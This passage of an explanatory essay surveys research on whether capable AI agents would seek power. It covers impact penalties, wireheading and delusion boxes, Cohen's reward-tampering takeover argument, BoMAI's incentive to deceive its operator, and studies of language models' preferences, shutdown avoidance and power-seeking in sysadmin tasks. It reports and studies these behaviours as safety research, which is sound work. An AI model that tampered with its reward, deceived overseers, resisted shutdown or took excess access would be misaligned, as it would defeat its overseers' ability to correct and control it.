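A simpler version, which had no model of the environment and looked only one step ahead, also failed the off-switch test. The agent had two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it at the first step looked almost the same as waiting, because the agent could still disable it at the second. With the experiment's discount rate of 0.996, comparing disabling the switch with waiting one step gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing it with actual shutdown gives 250. The successful version compared outcomes over several steps of inaction, so it detected the difference.

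The agents normally had 30 random auxiliary rewards, but five were enough. The paper takes this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others, so protecting a few random goals also tends to protect the one the designers care about.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on a much larger scale in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow, die and interact. The agent earned rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green cells that its reward function ignored. The agent had just one auxiliary reward, which a neural network produced from random exploration of the game.

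| Task | Side effects, compared with no penalty | Task reward, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, others appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task but never eliminated them. A cruder penalty on any difference from the starting state protected green cells well in the three tasks where little changed by itself. In the fourth task, where new cells kept appearing, the agent with this cruder penalty usually wandered without earning any reward.

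λ was hard to set in both studies. In the grid worlds, an agent with λ above 1 never reached the goal. Reaching it ended the episode and made every auxiliary reward unattainable, so the penalty equalled SCALE and the adjusted reward for finishing was 1 − λ, which was negative. In SafeLife, raising the final weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and raising it further made the agent stop moving. *RLVP* (2026) found a similar problem with a penalty on particular actions taken during a task. With this penalty and no reward for completing the task, success fell to zero in every training run.

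Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent is operating. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models or simple safety checks, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each step,

λ_(t+1) = λ_t + η × (ℓ_t − α),

where ℓ_t is the harm observed at that step, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designers will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α at 0.05, a completely harmful step raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 harmless steps offset one harmful step. In the long run, average harm settles at or below α. In tests on MACHIAVELLI, a set of games that records unethical choices, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

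This guarantee requires the default action to be safe enough and the harm to be visible. It also applies only to average harm, so an agent could behave perfectly for years, keeping its average very low, and then take over the town. Raising λ afterwards might have no effect.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead ranks a version of the penalty above the ordinary task, so the agent considers the task only when choosing among the actions that do best on the higher-ranked goals. Designers therefore don't need to set a weight between the two. The drawback of any strict ranking is that even a tiny reduction in the penalty outweighs any improvement in the task.

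Researchers also disagree about what to penalise. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses the step-by-step baseline but penalises only changes for the worse. By the reasoning of the 2019 paper, that wouldn't discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, when it should protect the people the agent affects. Protecting the agent's options often protects people too, since a broken vase is no use to anyone. But a broom that locked Mickey in a cupboard might leave its own options almost unchanged.

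A penalised agent is still a maximiser. Arbital warns that it would try to push its measured impact as close to zero as possible, which could itself lead to strange behaviour. If the measure had a flaw, the agent would have a reason to find and exploit it. A larger computer might help the broom predict its side effects more exactly, and the broom would acquire one if doing so reduced its future penalties by more than the penalty for the computer. Arbital therefore recommends combining a penalty with a small, achievable goal and a decision rule that doesn't search for the very best plan. Such an agent would be less likely to find a flaw in the measure, because it could stop at a plan with a low enough impact.

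## Goals about the world, about signals and about acts

In most of the examples so far, the broom's goal has been a full cauldron, which is a fact about the outside world. Mickey could instead have enchanted it to make the cauldron's gauge read "full", or to pour three pails of water. All three spells might produce the same behaviour when nothing goes wrong, but they differ in what could make the broom fail, and so in which capabilities it has reason to gain.

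The goal of having a full cauldron is world-directed, meaning that it is about how things are outside the agent, whether or not the agent observes them. A goal about the gauge reading is signal-directed, because it is about what the agent receives. The goal of pouring three pails is act-directed, because it is about what the agent does, regardless of the results.

| Goal | What could make the broom fail | What would make failure less likely |
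|---|---|---|
| The cauldron is full at sunset | A leak, a thief, a mistake about what "full" means | Inspections, spare pails, guards, a better understanding of the task |
| The gauge reads "full" at sunset | A broken gauge, a flat battery, a person who resets it | Control of the gauge, spare batteries, guards |
| The broom pours three pails | A dry well, a broken handle, a person who stops it | Three full pails and a few undisturbed minutes |

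### What each broom can be sure of

A broom with the world-directed goal knows the cauldron only through evidence. Say it thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the cauldron is full, and then checks a gauge that is right 999 times in 1,000. If the gauge reads "full", the chance rises to

(0.9 × 0.999)/(0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001) ≈ 0.9999,

which leaves a doubt of about one in 9,000. A second, independent gauge with the same reading would reduce the doubt to about one in nine million. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, some doubt always remains.

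A broom that only wants the gauge to read "full" has no such doubt at sunset, because the reading itself is its goal. Before sunset, it may still see some chance that the gauge will fail. It could get the right reading by carrying water, but painting the word "full" on the dial might be easier. The first broom has no reason to paint the dial, since this would leave the cauldron no fuller and make the gauge useless as evidence.

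The broom that wants to pour three pails can stop after the third, even if water is running across the floor. It may still be unsure whether one of the pails was empty. If its goal were only to send the command "pour" to its own arms three times, almost nothing outside it except an interruption could make it fail.

Act-directed goals need little capability only when the acts are easy and soon over. Some need far more. A broom that wants to pour a pail every hour for a thousand years has to keep itself running and keep the well from drying up. A broom that wants to recite a trillion digits of pi needs a lot of computing power.

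### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) compared what four idealised agents would do if they could choose their own input signals. They imagined a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent alter its inputs just before they arrive. At each step, the agent acts on the outside world and also writes a program for the box.

| Agent | What it tries to maximise | What it does with the box |
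|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward that arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Its chance of receiving observations that count as success, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | The number of inputs it predicts correctly | Makes its inputs predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | What it learns about its environment | Mostly leaves the box alone |

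Suppose the reward-seeking agent assigns probability P to having a delusion box, and expects an average reward of r if it has one but doesn't use it. It will start using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, this threshold is two thirds.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so success is worth 1/8 after three steps and 1/256 after eight. If faking success takes three steps and achieving it takes eight, the agent prefers to fake it once P exceeds 1/32. Despite its name, this agent has a signal-directed goal, because its utility function depends only on its observations. The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the box because it can learn nothing about the rest of the world from a program it wrote itself.

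Researchers call this kind of self-deception wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats pressed a lever to send electric current into their own brains. *Superintelligence 12* notes that animals usually have to do something in the outside world to reach the internal states they want, whereas an AI with access to its own workings could produce those states directly.

One remedy is to define the agent's utility function over its model of the environment instead of over its raw inputs. The agent then judges a plan to use the box by its current goals, and expects that using the box won't affect the cauldron. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach but notes that it requires an accurate model. Agents with inaccurate models, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, will also fail in much simpler ways.

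An agent absorbed in its own perfect reward may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau considered what happens when the environment can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always does the same thing and earns no reward. An agent that knows its environment and uses the box well gets a reward of 1 at every step for as long as its program survives. An agent whose only aim was to keep its program intact would have exactly the same utility function, so the two behave identically. Ring and Orseau expect reward-seeking agents that have to learn about their environment to end up behaving this way too.

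The reward-seeking agent can keep watching for threats while it uses the box, because it needs the box to change only its reward. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations, so it can no longer watch for them. It might therefore try to make itself safe before using the box, by hiding, removing threats or negotiating.

An agent that wants only to survive won't always seek more capability. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. Once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it will stop trying that action, and may never find out whether the action has since become safe and useful.

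Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. Such an agent resists wireheading, but that doesn't mean it would seek little capability, because it would have the most lasting use for laboratories, telescopes and computers.

### How an agent could discover its reward channel

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that a sufficiently advanced agent could work out for itself that its reward is open to interference. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 representing how good the world is. A camera films the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as reward.

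The agent can explain its past rewards either as the number on the box or as the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't tell from past experience which explanation is right. But it can test them by putting a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, and the agent will conclude that it should control what the camera records.

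Cohen lists six assumptions behind the prediction that such an agent would seize power:

- The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
- It plans rationally and understands the value of information.
- It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
- Testing the explanations costs it little.
- Its possible actions are rich enough to include some way of taking over.
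- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents if winning is possible.

The third assumption probably fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler theory than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be tampered with. An agent that works in the outside world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the second theory adds little complexity.

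Designers might try to rule out the unwanted explanation by covering the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those rewards as void. But the agent could then suppose that its reward is whatever the camera records while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks measures like this might eventually make the unwanted explanation too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like to see research on such measures.

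If an agent that cares about the distant future tampered with its reward, people might notice and switch it off the next day. To be sure of high reward for a million years, it would also have to stop them. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* gives the example of an agent that earns reward when its camera detects a human smile. It might glue a photograph of a smiling person to the camera, then eliminate anyone who might remove the photograph.

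Cohen expects such an agent to take precautions even against comets if this would cut the chance of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million. That adds only 0.0000009 to the probability of success, but Cohen argues that using energy doesn't count against a plan unless something in the agent's goal makes it count. He does expect an agent that is already almost certain of maximal reward for ever to be wary of some actions, such as taking its own computer apart, because it would have little to gain and a lot to lose if something went wrong.

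He also says that the agent can always use more energy to build a more secure "fortress" around its sensors, and always will. This is true only if, as in Arbital's condition about the last erg, each further use of energy does more good than harm by the agent's own standards.

An agent could seek power even if its goal isn't about a signal. Cohen allows that an agent convinced that only the number on the box matters might also seek power, to make sure that the world goes well, though by his definition of the box its efforts would be good for the world. So what the goal is about may affect how the agent uses power more than whether it seeks it.

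### Caring about a single episode

An agent has no reason to secure its signal's future if it doesn't care about that future. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this principle to design an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room, where an operator reads its answers and types in its rewards. It cares only about reward in the current episode, which ends when the door opens. By the time its actions can affect the outside world, the episode is over, so power outside the room can't increase the reward it cares about.

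BoMAI still has a reason to seek power inside the room. If the operator leaves early, BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of deception as a fault that people could discover and correct over later episodes, because it wouldn't lead to a takeover.

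There is still a loophole, because BoMAI might consider the hypothesis that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the evidence as well as the true one. If it acted on this hypothesis, BoMAI could try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number.

The designers therefore gave BoMAI a bias against hypotheses that need a lot of memory to predict what happens during an episode. The starting weight of a hypothesis that needs ℓ cells of memory is proportional to

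β^ℓ,

where β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.5, ten extra cells make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely at the outset. A hypothesis that links the current reward to outside events has to keep track of both the room and the outside world during the episode, so it should need more memory than one that tracks only the room.

If that assumption about memory holds and nobody tampers with the computer, the probability that BoMAI eventually relies only on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The researchers found that successful game-playing programs used more memory in larger environments, which is indirect evidence for the assumption.

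Because the result holds only "eventually", it gives no guarantee for the early episodes. BoMAI is also impossible to run in practice, since it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) presents the design as an exception to instrumental convergence. The design does show that a very capable maximiser need not seek power over the outside world. But this result depends on the short horizon, the sealed room and the bias against certain hypotheses, and a goal about signals does not guarantee any of these.

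### Counting states, observations and acts

The counting arguments also depend heavily on the kind of goal. Turner showed this with an agent that flips the pixels of an image. In a simpler version of his example, an agent faces a screen and four buttons that each turn it a different colour. The agent first decides whether to break the screen, which would leave it blank for good. Either way, the agent then presses three buttons, one after another.

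For any utility function without ties, we can count how many rearrangements of its utilities make it better to keep the screen working. That number depends on what we treat as a separate outcome.

| What the utility function covers | Outcomes if the screen is broken | Outcomes if it works | Share of arrangements that favour a working screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final colour only | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
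| Everything the screen shows | 1 | 64 | 64/65 |
| Everything the screen shows and every button pressed | 64 | 64 | 1/2 |

With ten button presses instead of three, the share in the middle row rises above 99.9999 per cent, while the shares in the other two rows stay the same. A longer future adds many more sequences of colours but no new final colours.

In the last row, there is no convergence. An agent that breaks its screen can no longer control what it sees, but it can still choose which buttons to press. A utility function that can assign any value to any sequence of presses is as likely to favour a given sequence on a blank screen as a given sequence on a working one. Turner concluded that the best behaviour for such random goals would tend to look like random twitching. He thought that adding chance events to the environment would not restore any interesting convergence, but he did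 not work out that case.

This resembles Gallow's even odds between any two acts. The bias he describes towards having more choices later does not apply here, because the agent has as many later choices after the screen breaks as before.

Ranking real goals by danger from this table would be a mistake. The middle row counts utility functions that might, for no reason, value the sequence red, green, red at 0.9 and the sequence red, green, blue at 0.1. "The gauge reads 'full'" is a far simpler goal, and a painted dial might satisfy it. The last row offers little reassurance, because goals about acts include copying every move the most power-hungry agent would make.

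The differences between the rows also depend on what the screen shows. If it displayed a record of every button press even when broken, each sequence of presses would produce a different sequence of observations. Convergence would then disappear from the middle row too.

### Dreamland

In another objection to counting, Thorstad returns to the world in which an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, and replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in a single step, but can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

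If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering a room, for most reward functions. Suppose Dreamland has 96 states, the two rooms have four corners in total, and the agent can stay in any of Dreamland's states indefinitely. An agent that maximises its average reward will enter Dreamland whenever the highest of these 100 rewards is there. If no two rewards are equal, this is true of 96 per cent of the ways to arrange the rewards. When there was only a single shutdown state, at most a quarter of arrangements favoured it.

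Thorstad sees a dilemma for anyone who uses the theorem to predict that AI will resist shutdown. One option is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. But then developers could easily avoid the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland, because most of the agents would go there.

The other option is to say that a sophisticated agent would realise that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, and so would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he points out that it abandons the counting argument. If an agent treats 96 ways of counting sheep much like a single shutdown state, then the number of states an action leads to is little help in predicting whether the agent will choose it.

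Goals about the world help with the second option. A broom whose goal is a full cauldron is indifferent between the states in Dreamland, because none of them affects the cauldron. It compares the chance of a full cauldron if it enters Dreamland with the chance if it keeps working. If these are 0.90 and 0.99, it keeps working, and adding a million more kinds of sheep-counting to Dreamland would not change its choice. The same comparison gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

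This reply explains why a particular broom would resist both shutdown and Dreamland, but it doesn't justify the percentages. If the cauldron is the same whichever corner the broom stands in, the broom has no more reason to seek extra corners than extra dreams. To find out how many agents would avoid shutdown, we would have to count only the outcomes that differ in ways the agents care about, which requires knowing something about their goals.

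The reply also doesn't cover every kind of agent. An agent with a signal-directed goal might willingly enter Dreamland if it could get a perfect signal there and expected nobody to interfere. One that valued certain computations for their own sake might find real differences between the states. Even a broom with a world-directed goal wouldn't object to Dreamland if it thought it could do nothing more to help the cauldron.

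### Agents that care only about their own output

An agent with a goal about the external world has a lasting doubt about its success, which it has reason to reduce. It also has reason to prefer influence over that world to any number of harmless internal states. This doesn't mean that the agent will threaten anyone. Thorstad points out that an agent can want to be better placed to achieve its goals when those goals are to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. It also doesn't show that useful agents must have goals about the external world.

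Some people propose building agents whose goals concern only the quality of their own work. A coding agent, for example, might have goals only about the code it writes. Existing chess programs are a partial model. They play far better than any human, but they choose only among legal moves and never try to hack the computer or insult their opponents. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, has the goal of winning games in the outside world, where money and an intact power supply can help.

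An agent's goal can also include its own acts without making the agent useless. Imagine a trading agent that gets a utility of 1 for doing whatever a pure profit-maximiser would do, as long as that is legal, and for making no trades otherwise. It gets 0 for anything else. This agent is an expected-utility maximiser, and it would earn as much as the profit-maximiser whenever the most profitable action was legal. It would have no reason to break the law for a larger profit.

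Training such agents may be harder than training agents to get results. For example, profits are known every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Developers could train an unconstrained agent and then train another to imitate only its acceptable actions, but this would require two rounds of training, and the first agent might be dangerous. A method called MONA instead rewards an agent based on the immediate result of each step and an overseer's opinion of the action. The agent then gains nothing from a plan that takes several steps to interfere with its reward.

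"The quality of its own work" can also describe any of the three kinds of goal. If good work means code that works for its users, the goal is world-directed, and the agent can always run more tests or try to control the computers that will run the code. If it means code that passes the tests or gets a high score, the goal is signal-directed, and the agent has a reason to alter the tests. If it means code written by a set method, the agent needs only the capability that the method requires, but the developers have to find a method that reliably produces good code.

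## Do capable systems fit the model

The argument about capability applies to an AI system only if the system behaves at least roughly like an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro expected advanced systems to do so because agents that don't are vulnerable to needless losses. Philosophers have since found gaps in that reasoning, and researchers have begun to test how well language models fit the description.

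### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny for each improvement. It starts with an apple and pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again and three pennies fewer. A trader could repeat the cycle until the agent had no money left, so philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) considers cases where the agent knows in advance which choices it will face, so we can't blame its loss on ignorance.

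*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) divides the argument from such losses into three premises:

- An agent that breaks any of the four conditions behind expected utility theory will accept some series of trades that ends in a certain loss.
- Highly capable AI won't accept such trades, because developers, competition and other AI systems will all push it towards competence.
- Knowing that an AI behaves as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

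Bales rejects all three. The first fails for continuity, the condition that some lottery over a better and a worse option is exactly as good as an option in between. An agent might break this condition by refusing any risk of a particular disaster, however small. It would pay a penny to avoid a risk of 10 per cent, 0.1 per cent or one in a billion. That may be unwise, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it doesn't suffer a certain loss.

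Breaking this condition wouldn't make an agent less interested in capability. A broom that thought an empty cauldron infinitely worse than a lost penny would pay a penny for any improvement in its chance of filling the cauldron, however slight.

Bales challenges the second premise by pointing out that company boards vote by majority even though this can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Fierce competition between companies hasn't ended majority voting. A circular preference does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. An agent with perfectly ordered preferences can still lose its money to a fraudster or a better-informed investor, so developers might do more good by teaching an agent about finance than by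 putting its preferences in order.

Omohundro expected self-redesigning systems to remove such flaws, but Bales gives a reason why they might not. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that keeps the first two preferences but reverses the third. The successor would pay to get A instead of C. Because the AI prefers C to A, it would see the successor as paying to make things worse.

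Bales also notes that maximising expected utility exactly, over a detailed model of the world, takes an unmanageable amount of computation. He accepts the weaker claim that pressure to avoid losses moves AI systems some way towards maximising, especially in situations they often meet.

### Options an agent can't compare

Elliott Thornley, who later proposed the risk-averse AIs, disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Writers on AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that any agent other than an expected-utility maximiser risks a needless loss. Thornley found that none of these theorems shows this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they restrict only an agent's degrees of belief. The Complete Class Theorem concerns strategies that no other strategy beats, but it assumes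 that the agent can compare all its options.

Completeness is the assumption that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent may not satisfy it. In Thornley's example, someone has to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If the person were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still prefer neither, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

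An agent with a gap in its preferences can avoid a money pump by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose it has the egg and a dollar. It doesn't prefer them to the album, so it may swap them for the album. It doesn't prefer the album to the egg alone, so without the rule it may then swap the album for the egg, losing a dollar overall. With the rule, it keeps the album, because the egg alone is worse than the egg and the dollar it gave up.

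Thornley shows that this rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind. The rule also never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. Gustafsson gives separate money pumps for the other three conditions, but they all assume completeness.

One reader replied that an agent following the rule would look from the outside as if it had complete preferences, at least after it had encountered most of the options. Bales likewise suspects that the money-pump argument for completeness works if we only want to predict behaviour.

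An agent with preferential gaps can still have reason to gain capability. Suppose a broom cares about both a full cauldron and a dry floor, but can't always weigh one against the other. It still prefers a 0.99 chance of a full cauldron to a 0.90 chance if the floor will be equally dry. But if the bigger pail that raises the chance also splashes the floor, the broom may have no preference between using the pail and leaving it alone. Preferential gaps therefore weaken the case for gaining capability only when the gain has side effects.

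### Any behaviour maximises something

Bales's objection to the third premise is that we can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. The agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back may have wanted a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. More generally, we can give a utility of 1 to whatever an agent actually does and 0 to everything else, so even a broom lying on the floor counts as maximising expected utility.

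So we can't predict anything about an agent from describing it as an expected-utility maximiser until we limit which utility functions it might have. Bales suggests looking for limits in how developers train AI, or arguing that capable systems will tend to have fairly simple utility functions. For example, we can predict a good deal about an agent that gets one unit of utility for every game of chess it wins, no matter when, where or how many.

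We can also test the model by checking how simple a utility function it needs. A program that takes a tenth of its actions at random may be very short, but a utility function that made every one of those actions the best available would have to be extremely complicated. We learn something from a utility function only if it is much simpler than the behaviour it describes and predicts choices that we didn't use to construct it.

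### Language models' choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 23 language models in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each model many times which of two outcomes it would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders.

Models sometimes answer the same question differently, so the researchers gave each outcome x an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x². The probability of choosing x over y is then

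P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest, preferences were circular in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the quarter expected from random answers. The larger models also valued lotteries closer to their expected utility. In 20 two-step scenarios, they tended to value the first step according to where it was likely to lead, as an agent with instrumental goals would. This pattern disappeared when the probabilities were replaced with unrealistic ones.

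The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest measured utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for an interest in power by scoring each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Most models moderately preferred gaining power without coercion, and this preference didn't change with model size. Larger models increasingly disliked coercive power, with some exceptions. They also tended to dislike futures in which their own preferences were reversed, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. The researchers add that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

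These results are good evidence that large models answer questions about the world consistently. But the answers had no effect on what happened, so the experiment couldn't show whether a model would act to bring about the outcomes it said it preferred.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models their preferred outcomes as prizes. They first measured seven models' preferences over policies and over saving lives from different countries, religions and animal species. A fitted utility function predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

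Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. It was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model ranked this outcome highly for half the entries and low for the other half. Three AI judges compared the entries without knowing which kind of outcome was attached to each.

| What the researchers compared | How often the first kind of entry won |
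|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. An agent that cared about the prize would have tried harder if that raised its chance of winning. The models responded to a plain instruction instead, which suggests that they were complying with the prompt rather than pursuing the outcomes they had ranked.

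The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they did respond to harmful prizes, so they weren't ignoring the offers altogether. Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to oppose. The poorer work could therefore come from a trained reluctance to take part in something harmful, which is closer to an act-directed goal than to a desire to change the world.

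The experiment also doesn't rule out every effect of these preferences. A 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effect on how well they performed tasks.

### Balanced goals that turn into excess

An agent can also fail to fit the model by pursuing something other than the goal it was given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave two small language models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) simple tasks that called for moderation. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt, and saw its full history and latest rewards at every step.

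In one task, two models each had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. Both usually succeeded. When they had to do this for two independent quantities, they often succeeded for a while and then drove one far beyond its target.

In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini began adding 15 units at a time to the second quantity, then 20, then 25, and by the end more than 300. That quantity finished 10,978 units above its target of 100, while the first stayed close to its target. Each unit added earned a reward of 1, but each unit of distance from the target carried a penalty of 10 at every step. Near the end, the model received about 325 in reward and about 110,000 in penalties per step.

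In another task, the model had ten units per step to divide between two stocks, with smaller rewards as each stock grew. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first stock from the eleventh step onwards. By the end, the first stock had grown from 110 to 1,076 and the second from 120 to 154. Before penalties for imbalance, the reward formula gives a total of about 254 for that growth, compared with about 337 for an even final split.

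The models in these runs were failing to maximise the rewards available to them, even though their behaviour resembled that of the runaway maximiser in the paperclip stories. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, or that their training may have favoured adding rewards together in a way that makes extremes look best. They also suggest that the models may drift into strange behaviour during long, repetitive tasks, or copy patterns in their own earlier actions.

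Copying explains more of the evidence than a hidden desire for more does. In a third task, harvesting a resource that grew back, GPT-4o mini repeatedly took 2, 3 and then 4 units while the stock stayed at its maximum of 20. A model that wanted as much as possible would have taken more. The steady increases of 5 in the runaway case also look like the model continuing a sequence. The model gained nothing it could use for another purpose in either case, so the experiment isn't evidence of capability-seeking. It does show that a model given a bounded goal may not behave in a bounded way.

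Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate a consistent wrong goal from erratic behaviour by dividing a model's errors into bias, which is the same each time, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. A broom that always pours two pails too few has only bias, while one that is equally likely to pour two too many or two too few has only variance, although its errors are just as large.

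The share of error that came from variance rose with model size in some experiments and not in others, so Hägele and colleagues doubt that size alone will eliminate it. They expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. Their results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that larger models have more consistent preferences, because a model can rank outcomes consistently and still carry out tasks erratically. An erratic agent can also have a lasting goal, and can still achieve it by continuing to work towards it after mistakes.

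### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning trains a model to get results, so one might expect it to produce more instrumental behaviour than training on examples. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested this on one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. That training began with worked examples, moved to pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program could check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

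At each point, the researchers gave the model the same 76 tasks from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025. The tasks cover behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, self-copying, hacking and deception. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of this kind.

| Point in training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After worked examples | 25.0% |
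| After better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Comparing only the first and last rows would have missed the rise in between, much of which came before reinforcement learning began. The researchers tested a larger model, with 32 billion parameters, only after the worked examples and at the end, and its figure fell from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

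The height of the peak is doubtful because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55 per cent of the answers at step 200, where two coin tosses would agree half the time. At the end of training the judges agreed on 88 per cent. The researchers also checked whether harmful wording in the tasks could explain the pattern, but the tasks' framing accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores. They cut off every answer at 1,024 tokens, or word fragments, so if later versions of the model reasoned at greater length, some might have run out of space before describing a plan.

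The study is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more instrumental behaviour. It is weaker evidence about agents that learn from long tasks in the outside world, since money and continued operation are little help in solving a set mathematics problem. The benchmark also measures what a model writes about an imagined situation, and Alparslan and colleagues stress that such an answer doesn't establish that the model has a matching goal of its own.

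### Taking more than the task needs

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested what models take when given real tools by putting seven leading models in charge of an isolated Linux computer. The researchers worked out the least access and the fewest resources each task required, and counted only what a model took beyond that as seeking power. For example, a model asked to create a user who could read the system's logs but not change them would count as seeking power if it also gave itself unlimited access to the computer.

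The models did ten tasks in a row and could see the names of the remaining ones, so extra access might have been useful later. In some conditions, models were told they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 per cent of their tests. Across 2,800 tasks, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5 per cent for each model, after a correction for false positives from the AI judges. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected power-seeking every time.

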